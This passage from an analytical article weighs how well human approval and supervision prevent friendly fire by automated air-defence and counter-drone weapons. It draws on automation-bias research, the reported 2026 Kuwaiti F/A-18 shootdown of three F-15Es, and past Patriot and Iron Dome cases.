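More accurate software can make operators less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers halve the share of friendly drones that the software proposes to attack, from one in 15 to one in 30. If operators relax and catch 60 per cent of the mistakes instead of 80 per cent, the weapon fires on one friendly drone in 75, the same share as before.

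### Three jets over Kuwait

Later reporting has strengthened the evidence that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, though no official finding has confirmed this. The loss looked at first like another Patriot failure, and New Lines Magazine connected it with the dangers of AI on 5 March.

On the day of the shooting, CENTCOM, the American command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM also said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that an investigation was under way. "Air defences" can mean fighters as well as ground-based missiles, so the statement fits either theory.

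An unnamed American official told The Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets, according to The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026). Another unnamed official said the shootdown happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. A video that appears to show the F/A-18 attacking at close range has circulated online, but The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) could not confirm that it was genuine.

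By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) was presenting the F/A-18's role as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, is more cautious, attributing the losses only to friendly fire and citing the American command. As of early December, neither government appears to have published its investigation's findings.

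If the reports are right, a trained pilot in a cockpit made this mistake, possibly while close enough to see the other aircraft. The former fighter pilot said that a pilot on air defence normally sends an IFF query first and, if no friendly reply comes, moves in to identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot added that failing to reply does not make an aircraft a lawful target unless it also shows hostile intent. Nobody has publicly explained why these steps failed or said whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, so Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous.

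The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* described such a mistake within visual range as hard to believe and raised the possibility that the attack was deliberate. No published evidence establishes that it was. If it was, the case would be one of crime or sabotage and would show nothing about identification.

If the pilot fired by mistake, which is the likelier explanation, the case is strong evidence that a human decision is not enough to protect friendly aircraft. It would also weaken the common argument that software will repeat an error while a person errs only once, because a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile can apparently fire at every aircraft in it. But the case provides little evidence about whether software would have done better. The fighter's displays may have influenced the pilot, and their role in the decision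 is not public.

In a more recent case, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the military's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. This loss is even harder to classify because the military has not said what kind of aircraft fired or how its crew or software chose the target. The Pentagon has also announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone who searches its future records for such cases will need both phrases.

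### When people held their fire

People sometimes stop a wrong shot, though a list of incidents can't show how often. The table compares three documented cases of this with two in which people checked and fired anyway.

| Case | What people had to go on | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery in southern Iraq, 2003 | Flight data behind the missile symbol | More than the batteries further north had | Held fire, despite orders to launch |
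| Patriot battery near Karbala, the day after it fired on an F/A-18 | Fifteen supposed missiles at once, from a system they had stopped trusting | Unknown | Held fire |
| Iron Dome crew that fired at an Israeli F-15, 2021 | Not public | Seconds before impact | Destroyed their own missile in flight |
| Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, 2003 | An IFF query that a real missile would not have answered either | Between a few seconds and a minute | Fired |
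| Frigate Hessen, 2024 | Allies who did not identify the drone | Enough to ask | Fired and missed |

The southern battery is the best evidence that human approval can prevent friendly fire. Its officers checked the software's label against flight data from the same radar that produced the label. A useful check must therefore show the operator something that could contradict the software's conclusion, but it doesn't always need a second sensor. The radar data would not help if the software had correctly classified a drone and the only doubt was who owned it.

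The officers of the battery near Karbala were less selective in refusing to fire, because they had lost faith in every track. This protected friendly aircraft but would also have let real missiles through, just as switching the weapon off would. In the formula above, they raised both *c* and *r*.

### Watching instead of approving

Under supervised autonomy, the weapon fires unless the operator objects. If it targets a friendly drone while the operator is distracted or unsure, it destroys a drone that would have survived if each shot had required approval. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Supervisors are especially prone to errors of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, so it provides no direct evidence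 about supervised weapons.

A supervisor who does not stop a shot may also feel less responsible for it than an operator who approves one. Psychological studies cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same.

The person approving an attack often has too little time to identify the target. In the experiment, participants had at least seven seconds to examine a still picture of one aircraft, with nothing else to do. An interceptor closing at 50 metres a second covers 350 metres in seven seconds. At that distance, a half-metre quadcopter is less than two pixels wide in the image from the camera described earlier. A supervisor who checked ten interceptors in turn, for six seconds each, would look at each one only once a minute.

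The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had made the decision to fire, so Brookings goes too far in arguing that automation and its speed were probably sufficient by themselves to cause the loss. But Breaking Defense pointed out that the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had adopted measures intended to put people firmly in control. Hawley has called this kind of arrangement, between manual control and full, reliable automation, the "dangerous middle ground".

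Supervision works better if the weapon has to report its target and wait before attacking. The patrolling drone could follow the circling aircraft for a minute while its supervisor compares the track with the flight list and calls the neighbouring brigade. The supervisor would then have the same information and time as an operator who approves each shot, and an enemy drone would gain only a minute. Designers would still have to decide what the weapon does if jamming cuts the link during that minute, because if it fires by default, the supervisor could not stop it from attacking a friendly drone.
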